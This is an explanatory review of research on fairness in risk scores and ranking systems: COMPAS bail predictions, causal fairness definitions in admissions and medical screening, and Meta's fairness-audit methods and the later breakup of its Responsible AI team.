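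A high false positive rate also does not show that a model has poor information about a group. In the Broward data, the model ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 76% of the time for black defendants and 75% of the time for white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that they could equalise the false positive rates by making the predictions for black defendants worse, until the model was right only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

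These are strong arguments against targeting equal false positive rates, but they don't show that the extra burden on harmless people in group A is unimportant. The 2017 paper offers ways to reduce that burden without setting separate cutoffs, such as collecting better data, raising the cutoff for everyone, or replacing jail with supervision in the community. *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, a conference poster by academics in philosophy and bioethics, connects the mathematical measures to different egalitarian ideas and treats the case for using each measure as dependent on context.

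### Calibrated scores that discriminate

Calibration was the developers' main defence of COMPAS, but the 2017 paper warns that a dishonest designer could satisfy it easily. A designer who wanted to keep group A out of jail could discard all the information that distinguishes its 200 members and give each of them the group's average risk of 40%. The score would be calibrated because 40% of them would reoffend. With a 50% cutoff, the court would release everyone in A and still detain 50 people in B.

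A bank can do the reverse by scoring applicants only on their neighbourhood. If black applicants mostly live in areas with high default rates, the bank can turn down nearly all of them, including those with excellent credit, and still show that its scores are calibrated. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. The researchers had no evidence that anyone had built a risk score this way on purpose, but a designer could get the same result by carelessly leaving out useful information. An auditor therefore needs to see the data and the model as well as the scores.

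### The case against formal definitions

In the 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel extended these arguments to three kinds of definition of fairness: rules that ignore protected traits such as race and gender, rules that equalise error rates or detention rates, and calibration. They thought that calibration was desirable but too weak, and that the other two could harm the people they were meant to protect.

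Gender is their best example of how ignoring a trait can cause harm. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores gender overstates women's risk. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A court that uses the same cutoff for both therefore holds women to a harsher standard. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and the state's Supreme Court approved the practice in 2016.

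In their example on error rates, they supposed that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which makes 25% risk the best cutoff. Equalising false positive rates in Broward County would then require cutoffs of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (The paper prints these the other way round, but that would widen the gap, and its discussion assumes that white defendants face the stricter rule.) The rule would jail some white defendants whose risk is too low to justify it. Black communities could suffer too, because the rule would release some dangerous black defendants, and most victims of violent crime know the person responsible.

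This last step assumes that communities mainly gain when their high-risk members are detained. Whether they do depends on how jail affects defendants and their families, which is again a question about *c*.

All of this work evaluates rules as written, but courts don't always follow them. Some judges already mentally discount women's risk scores. Police and prosecutors may change whom they arrest or charge once they know how the court will respond. A tool may also work poorly outside the place where it was developed. Jurisdictions across the country used the Ohio Risk Assessment System, which its developers built from a sample of 452 Ohio defendants.

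Corbett-Davies and Goel accepted these limits, but pointed out that the alternative is human judgement, which has its own biases. The 2017 paper cites a study that gives their reply some support. Researchers in Virginia randomly chose pretrial agencies to adopt supervision guidelines based on a risk tool. Defendants at those agencies were nearly twice as likely to be released, and those released were less risky on average. The study tested whether the guidelines helped overall, but not whether they were fair to each group.

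### What changed in 2023

The journal version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* adds Johann Gaebler, Hamed Nilforoshan and Shroff as authors. It combines the 2018 paper with *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, a 2022 paper by Nilforoshan and others. The authors now divide definitions of fairness into those that limit the effect of decisions on group disparities and those that limit the effect of protected traits on decisions. They no longer treat calibration as a separate kind of fairness, but still say designers should check it.

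The main examples also changed, from bail to diabetes screening and college admissions. Diabetes screening makes the argument for a single cutoff clearer because the same patient bears the inconvenience of the test and benefits from early treatment. Doctors following a 1.5% risk cutoff would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. To screen 75% of each group, they would need cutoffs of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans, and would then miss some Asian patients who need the test and test some white patients who don't. Ignoring race causes similar errors, because a nominal 1.5% cutoff on a race-blind score corresponds to a true risk of about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients.

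Corbett-Davies, Goel and their new co-authors conceded that a race-blind score may still be better in some cases. Race-specific scores can encourage false beliefs about innate differences, and the loss from leaving race out is sometimes small.

College admissions are harder, because places are limited and people disagree about what a college's goals should be. The authors imagine a committee whose members all value both academic preparation and diversity but weigh them differently. They call a policy "strongly Pareto dominated" if the college could adopt another policy that every member prefers.

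The strictest causal definition, counterfactual fairness, requires that an applicant's chance of admission would have been the same had they belonged to a different race. This covers indirect effects, such as race affecting test scores through schooling. A looser version, path-specific fairness, rules out only the causal paths that the designer considers illegitimate.

Under fairly mild conditions, these definitions force the college to run a lottery. Suppose the type of applicant with the highest chance of admission has a 90% chance. If their race had been different, they might have had any of a range of test scores, and fairness requires their average chance across those scores to be 90% as well. Since no applicant has a chance above 90%, every one of those scores must also carry a 90% chance. Repeating the argument in the other direction gives everyone in the first group the same chance,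 so the college can no longer use test scores at all. The result fails if changing race would shift everyone's score by the same fixed amount, because the college could then offset the shift with separate cutoffs. The authors consider such uniform effects unlikely.

Other causal definitions fail because they impose too many conditions. With two groups, the college has two cutoffs to set, but because places are limited, choosing one determines the other. Counterfactual equalised odds requires the groups to have equal admission rates both among applicants who would graduate and among those who would not. The college can't normally meet both conditions with the one cutoff it is free to choose. In a simulation of a million applicants competing for 250,000 places, the authors tested five causal definitions. Under each one, the college admitted a class that was both less diverse and less prepared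 than one it could have admitted.

The proof does not cover equal false positive rates, the measure at the centre of the COMPAS dispute. That definition imposes only one condition, so a policy can sometimes satisfy it without being dominated, and the paper's broadest claims are weaker for ordinary error-rate parity than for the causal definitions. Those claims also depend on the committee caring only about the makeup of the class. Someone who values a race-blind procedure for its own sake would not accept that a more diverse and better prepared class is always an improvement. The authors allow for that view, but argue that supporters of the popular definitions have often failed to explain the ethical basis for them.

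Their recommendations also changed in emphasis. In 2018 Corbett-Davies and Goel mostly defended treating equally risky people alike, with exceptions for cases such as admissions. In the 2023 admissions model, every policy worth considering sets a cutoff for each group, and the cutoffs may differ. The authors want people to choose these cutoffs by looking at the results. The US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions that same year, so an American college could not lawfully set them by race. The formal definitions still had political appeal. A 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass, sought to require equal error rates from pretrial risk tools.

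Their last example is a hospital programme for patients with complex needs, with room for about 1,000 of nearly 50,000 patients. Enrolling those most likely to have high medical costs would bring in 205 black patients. Equalising false negative rates, so that the programme missed the same share of high-cost patients in each race, would cut that to 113. It would also reduce the total number of high-cost patients enrolled from 758 to 747. Among women aged 25 to 34, equalising the rates would instead bring in more black patients. The authors saw no reason to prefer that increase to a larger or smaller one.

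The choice of what to predict may matter more than any of these constraints. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had shown that medical cost is a poor measure of medical need, because black patients often have worse access to care and so cost less than equally sick white patients. They suggested predicting health instead. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors estimated how much the programme would help each patient. This estimated benefit had almost no correlation (0.05) with a patient's number of chronic conditions, so a hospital that enrolled its sickest patients could still miss many of those it could help most.

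## Measuring fairness in Facebook's and Meta's systems

While a bail judge makes one decision about one defendant, a social network ranks posts for huge numbers of users, removes some automatically, and trains its models on examples labelled by paid workers. Anyone checking such a system for bias must first decide which part to check and whose interests count. Corbett-Davies and his colleagues at the company wrote six papers on these problems and on how to change a decision rule safely. Like his earlier work, the papers focus on cases close to the cutoff, which a company can find more easily when it can see its own models' scores.

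### Product, policy and implementation

Bakalar and colleagues sort fairness questions into three levels, using the example of a system that removes bullying posts. At the product level, they ask how to weigh the interests of people who post against those of people who read. At the policy level, they ask whether the written rule covers the kinds of abuse that particular groups face. At the implementation level, they ask whether labelers and models apply the rule as intended to everyone. Separating the levels helps send each problem to someone who can fix it, since an engineer can retrain a model but can't fix a badly drafted rule.

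Their statistical tests cover only implementation, and rely on a judgement from the other levels about how bad each mistake is. As with bail, that judgement sets the cutoff, which is the same for every group if each mistake is as bad for one group as for another. If leaving up a post that breaks a rule is *k* times as bad as removing a harmless one, the platform should remove posts with more than a 1/(1 + *k*) chance of breaking the rule. For example, if a platform considers wrongly removing a post ten times as bad as letting spam through, *k* is 0.1 and the cutoff is 91%.

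To check an existing system, the team estimates the actual share of violations among posts scoring close to its cutoff. The system might remove posts that score above 0.8, for example, but that score may not mean an 80% chance of a violation. A simple average of the nearby posts would usually be too low, because low scores are much more common and most posts in any range of scores fall near its lower end. The team instead fits a line through these posts, giving the closest ones the most weight, and reads off its value at the cutoff.

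Suppose a post at the removal threshold has a 75% chance of breaking the rules if it comes from group A, and a 60% chance if it comes from group B. The system is then removing B's posts on weaker evidence. These thresholds imply that a missed violation is one-third as bad as a wrongful removal for A, but two-thirds as bad for B. The difference may be intentional, but if it isn't, it is a fault to investigate.

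Equalising error rates has an extra problem on a platform, because users can manipulate them. If the platform tried to miss the same share of violations in every group, bad actors in one group could post a lot of obvious harassment. The model would catch it all, lowering the group's miss rate, and the platform would have to be more lenient towards the group's other posts to bring the rate back up.

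### Checking the people who label the data

The test for models assumes that the labels are correct. To test the labels too, an expert in the policy judges a sample of the same posts. The company then knows how often labelers flagged harmless posts and how often they missed violations, but not how sure they needed to be before flagging a post.

Bakalar and colleagues infer this using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s. The fast threshold test for police frisks used the same model of two overlapping bell curves. Here the curves describe how much harmless posts and violating posts each look like violations to the labeler, who flags anything above a fixed point. The calculation is easier than for frisks because the expert also judges posts that labelers didn't flag.

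Two formulas recover the flagging point *t* and the distance *d* between the centres of the curves:

- *t* = Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate)
- *d* = *t* − Φ⁻¹(false negative rate)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a standard bell curve into a position on it. If labelers wrongly flag 5% of harmless posts and miss 30% of violations in both groups, *t* is 1.64 and *d* is 2.17. Suppose 10% of group A's posts and 30% of group B's break the rule. A post right at the flagging point then has a 27% chance of being a violation if it comes from group A and a 59% chance if it comes from group B. Labelers therefore require a much higher chance of a violation before flagging group B's posts, even though their error rates are the same for both groups.

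If the posts are a mixture of obviously harmless, obviously violating and ambiguous ones, the two curves cannot represent them and the estimated cutoff will be wrong. The method also can't be used to determine whether labelers do badly on a group's posts because the posts are hard to judge or because the labelers rush. An expert who shares the labelers' prejudices would hide the bias.

### Deciding what data to collect

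When a model works badly for one group, Bakalar and colleagues recommend finding the cause instead of forcing a fairness measure to be equal across groups. One possible cause is a lack of training data. In *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues, 2022), Corbett-Davies, Goel and their co-authors worked out how to spend a fixed budget on collecting more data.

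Their example is a model that detects deforestation in satellite images of four countries. The budget is 1,000 units, and labelling an image costs two units in country 3 and one unit elsewhere. Images from one country also help the model in the others, but less than local images do. Extra images bring diminishing returns.

| Strategy | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Average performance |
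|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of images | 19.5 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| In proportion to land area | 19.7 | 16.7 | 19.7 | 17.6 | 18.4 |
| Equal performance | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Highest average | 25.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 |

The highest average performance comes from using 500 images each from countries 1 and 4, and none from the other two. Country 3 does worse than it would with equal numbers from each country, but country 2 still does better, because without the expensive images the budget covers 1,000 images instead of 800. It is odd to call a dataset equitable when it leaves out half the countries. This result depends on valuing performance equally in every country, but researchers can choose other weights. Giving country 4 one and a half times the weight of the others changes the best split to 143 images from country 1 and 857 from country 4.

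Researchers rarely know in advance how quickly a model will improve, so the proposed method is to buy data in small batches, using recent progress to estimate which group's next batch would add most to the weighted total. Cai and colleagues proved that this finds the best split if returns diminish and data from one group doesn't affect how much data from another helps, as when each group has its own model.

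They tested it by predicting an invented disease from simulated genomes of people of European and African descent, and it came close to the best achievable result across a wide range of weights. Always collecting data from the group with the worse model did badly, because the European model was worse at every sample size and this strategy kept spending money on it even when more data barely improved it. The researchers had chosen settings that made prediction easier for people of African descent, so the simulation is not evidence about which group real genetic studies serve better.

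### Sharing attention between users and producers

A music service that always recommends the most popular musicians may please most listeners while leaving new musicians without an audience. In *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021) looked for rankings that balance the interests of listeners and musicians. They measured a listener's benefit by how much the listener values each recommended item, giving more weight to items near the top, and a musician's benefit by the total attention their item receives.

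"Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance" compares rankings by ordering people from worst-off to best-off and adding up their benefits along the way. If three listeners get benefits of 1, 5 and 6, the running totals are 1, 6 and 12. A ranking that gives them 3, 4 and 5 has totals of 3, 7 and 12, which is better because the worst-off listener gains and the overall total stays the same. A perfectly equal ranking of 2, 2 and 2 is worse than the second ranking because its totals of 2, 4 and 6 are lower at every point. Under this definition, a ranking is fair if no other ranking improves the running totals for one side without lowering them somewhere for the other.

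The method finds fair rankings by maximising a sum in which extra benefit counts for less the better off someone already is. If the sum uses square roots, for example, raising a listener's benefit from 1 to 2 adds 0.41, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.16. The company chooses how strongly to favour the worst-off and how much weight to give producers. A producer's exposure depends on every listener's list, so the algorithm repeatedly re-sorts all the lists, giving neglected producers a boost, and blends the new lists with the old ones.

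Do and colleagues proved that this always gives a ranking that is fair by their definition. They also constructed an example of a system that recommends users to each other in which increasing the penalty on inequality drives everyone's benefit towards zero. On public listening data from Last.fm, their method gave listeners more total benefit than three alternatives when producers' exposure had to be fairly equal according to the Gini index, a common measure of inequality. When they measured inequality by standard deviation instead, a rival method designed to reduce standard deviation did best.

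Helping the worst-off users can greatly reduce the total benefit to all users. In a test that used public Twitter data to suggest people who would follow each other, a setting that strongly favoured the worst-off tenth of users raised their combined benefit from 120 to 280 but cut the total from about 17,000 to 6,400. The researchers treated estimated preferences as the truth in these tests. A real platform has only clicks and likes, and would have to assume that they mean the same thing for different users.

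### Would a user prefer someone else's recommendations?

*Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) presents a test of whether a user would be happier with the recommendations that the system gives somebody else. The test avoids comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Men and women can see different job adverts without the system failing, provided that each person prefers their own.

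The auditor sometimes shows a user what another user would have seen in the same situation, and records the response. It stops testing another user's recommendations once there is strong evidence that they offer no meaningful improvement, and reports envy if they are clearly better. To protect users during the audit, it tests other people's recommendations only when there is strong evidence that average satisfaction will stay above a chosen fraction of the normal level.

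Comparing every user with every other would be impractical, so Do and colleagues settled for a weaker guarantee. It states with 95% confidence that at least 90% of users would clearly prefer the recommendations of no more than 10% of other users to their own. Checking this requires comparing 41 users with 75 others each, regardless of the platform's size. If more than 10% of users were envious, the chance that a random sample of 41 included none of them would be less than 1.4%.

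They tested the audit on simulated recommenders built from Last.fm and MovieLens, a public film-rating dataset. They also showed that forcing equal satisfaction among users could create envy, while the best possible personal recommendations left nobody envious. On Last.fm, forcing equal satisfaction lowered total satisfaction from 1,726 to 1,552 and left 61% of users clearly preferring someone else's recommendations.

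But a system can also pass the audit by serving everyone equally badly. The simplest recommender in the simulations gave all users the same popular items, so nobody had reason to envy another user's recommendations. The audit can detect only whether some users would be better served by the recommendations others receive.

### Matched pair calibration

Korevaar and colleagues developed a test of whether a ranker undervalues items from one group. It applies the logic of the outcome test, but avoids infra-marginality by using the model's scores to find close decisions:

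1. Take the items that the system ranked for one user on one occasion.
2. Find pairs from different groups with nearly equal scores, where the item from the group being tested scores slightly lower.
3. Subtract the partner's outcome, such as whether the user clicked, from that of the lower-scoring item.
4. Average the differences over all pairs and users.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, and users click the slightly lower-ranked items from group A 12% of the time and their partners from group B 9% of the time. The 3-point gap suggests that the ranker undervalues group A. If the pairs are independent, the margin of error is about 2.7 points, so the gap is just large enough to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. With only 100 pairs, the margin would be about 8.5 points. In practice, one item can belong to several pairs, and the analyst has to allow for this.

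Comparing items within the same list matters because a score can be calibrated overall and still be unfair in every list. Suppose that, among items scored 10%, keen users click 16% of A's and 12% of B's, while casual users click 8% of A's and 4% of B's. If a quarter of A's items and three-quarters of B's go to keen users, both groups average 10%. The scores pass an ordinary calibration check, although each kind of user clicks A's items more often than B's at the same score. Korevaar and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation, and their test detected it.

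The test assumes that the ranker treats items with nearly equal scores as nearly interchangeable, and that a small score gap means much the same thing in every list. They also proved that if the result is positive, boosting the group would improve the ranking. The proof needs the stronger assumptions that the gap in outcomes is positive at every small difference in score and depends only on that difference. Clicks are harder to interpret because users pay less attention to lower positions. This makes the 3-point gap more convincing, since A's items were clicked more often despite their worse positions, but a gap in the other direction might reflect position alone. Comparing only neighbouring items reduces the problem.

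Using MovieLens data, the researchers treated film genres as groups and star ratings as outcomes. Documentaries earned 0.278 stars more than the films scored just above them. Raising all documentary scores by a third of a standard deviation cut the gap to 0.006, and lowering them by the same amount increased it to 0.507. Calibrating the scores for each genre left a gap of 0.066 and made the problem worse for musicals and thrillers.

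The test therefore responds to bias in the expected direction and can find gaps that remain after calibration. The evidence that correcting those gaps improves rankings is much weaker. Boosting documentaries raised a standard measure of ranking quality from 0.9590 to 0.9592, well within the margin of error, and no adjustment significantly improved on the original ranking.

### Changing a cutoff safely

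A company that already uses a cutoff may wonder whether another would work better. Trying many on the same data and choosing the one that performs best is risky, because some will look good by luck. Cho and colleagues simulated a case where no alternative beat the existing rule, and found that this approach led to a worse one more than 80% of the time.

Their method uses a random 20% of the data to pick promising cutoffs and the other 80% to test them. It estimates the gain from people with scores between the old and new cutoffs, since only their treatment would change. It subtracts a margin for error and recommends the change only if the result is above zero. Suppose the estimated gain is 2 points with a standard error of 1. If the company accepts a 5% risk of making things worse, the margin is 1.64 and the change passes. At a 1% risk, the margin is 2.33 and the company keeps its old rule.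 One version of the method tests a single cutoff. The other, CSPI-MT, tests several and uses a larger margin, since each extra test raises the chance that a cutoff passes by luck.

The researchers used artificial data and resampled records from a French experiment with 33,797 unemployed people, which compared publicly and privately run job counselling. They used age as the score. At a 5% risk, both versions found improvements more than twice as often as the best earlier method on two artificial datasets, and about 1.5 times as often on the French data. The error guarantee holds strictly only as samples become very large. It also concerns the average outcome, so a cutoff could pass while making one group worse off.

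### The Responsible AI team and the problem of outside checks

*Building AI That Works Better for Everyone*, by Kloumann and Tannen, describes Facebook's Responsible AI team as an interdisciplinary group that included a Fairness team, which helped product teams decide how to define and measure fairness. Engineers could use a tool called Fairness Flow to compare how models and labels performed for different groups, including after launch, but it could not analyse every type of model.

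In November 2023 the technology news outlet The Information reported that Meta had broken up the Responsible AI team. Most members moved to generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. A Meta spokesperson told CNBC that the team's former members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

None of the six papers includes results from company data. Bakalar and colleagues used hypothetical examples, and the other five papers used simulations or public datasets. Facebook said in March 2021 that the Responsible AI team had used these and other methods on an initial set of systems, but it did not name the systems or give figures. Outsiders can therefore check the mathematics, but not whether the methods made Facebook's products fairer.

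The company has good reasons to do some of this work itself. Matched pair calibration requires the model's scores, and the envy audit requires permission to change what users see. Publishing users' data could also violate their privacy. Bakalar and colleagues acknowledged that even the company had sometimes lacked the data to study certain groups because of privacy concerns.

Outsiders can still learn something without this access. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann bought job adverts on Facebook and found in 2021 that it delivered adverts for similar jobs to men and women at different rates, which qualifications did not explain. But outsiders can't easily tell from such an audit how much of a gap reflects users' own preferences.

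The objection is strongest where a test depends on the company's own judgement. Under the 2021 framework, unequal cutoffs are acceptable if the company has decided that mistakes are more serious for one group. An outsider who finds unequal cutoffs can't tell a deliberate priority from an excuse made up afterwards. Corbett-Davies warned in a 2017 paper on bail that auditors need to see the data and the model as well as the scores, and the same standard should apply to his employer. Meta could meet part of that standard without releasing anyone's personal data by publishing the groups it compared, how serious it judged each kind of mistake to be, and the cutoffs it found.
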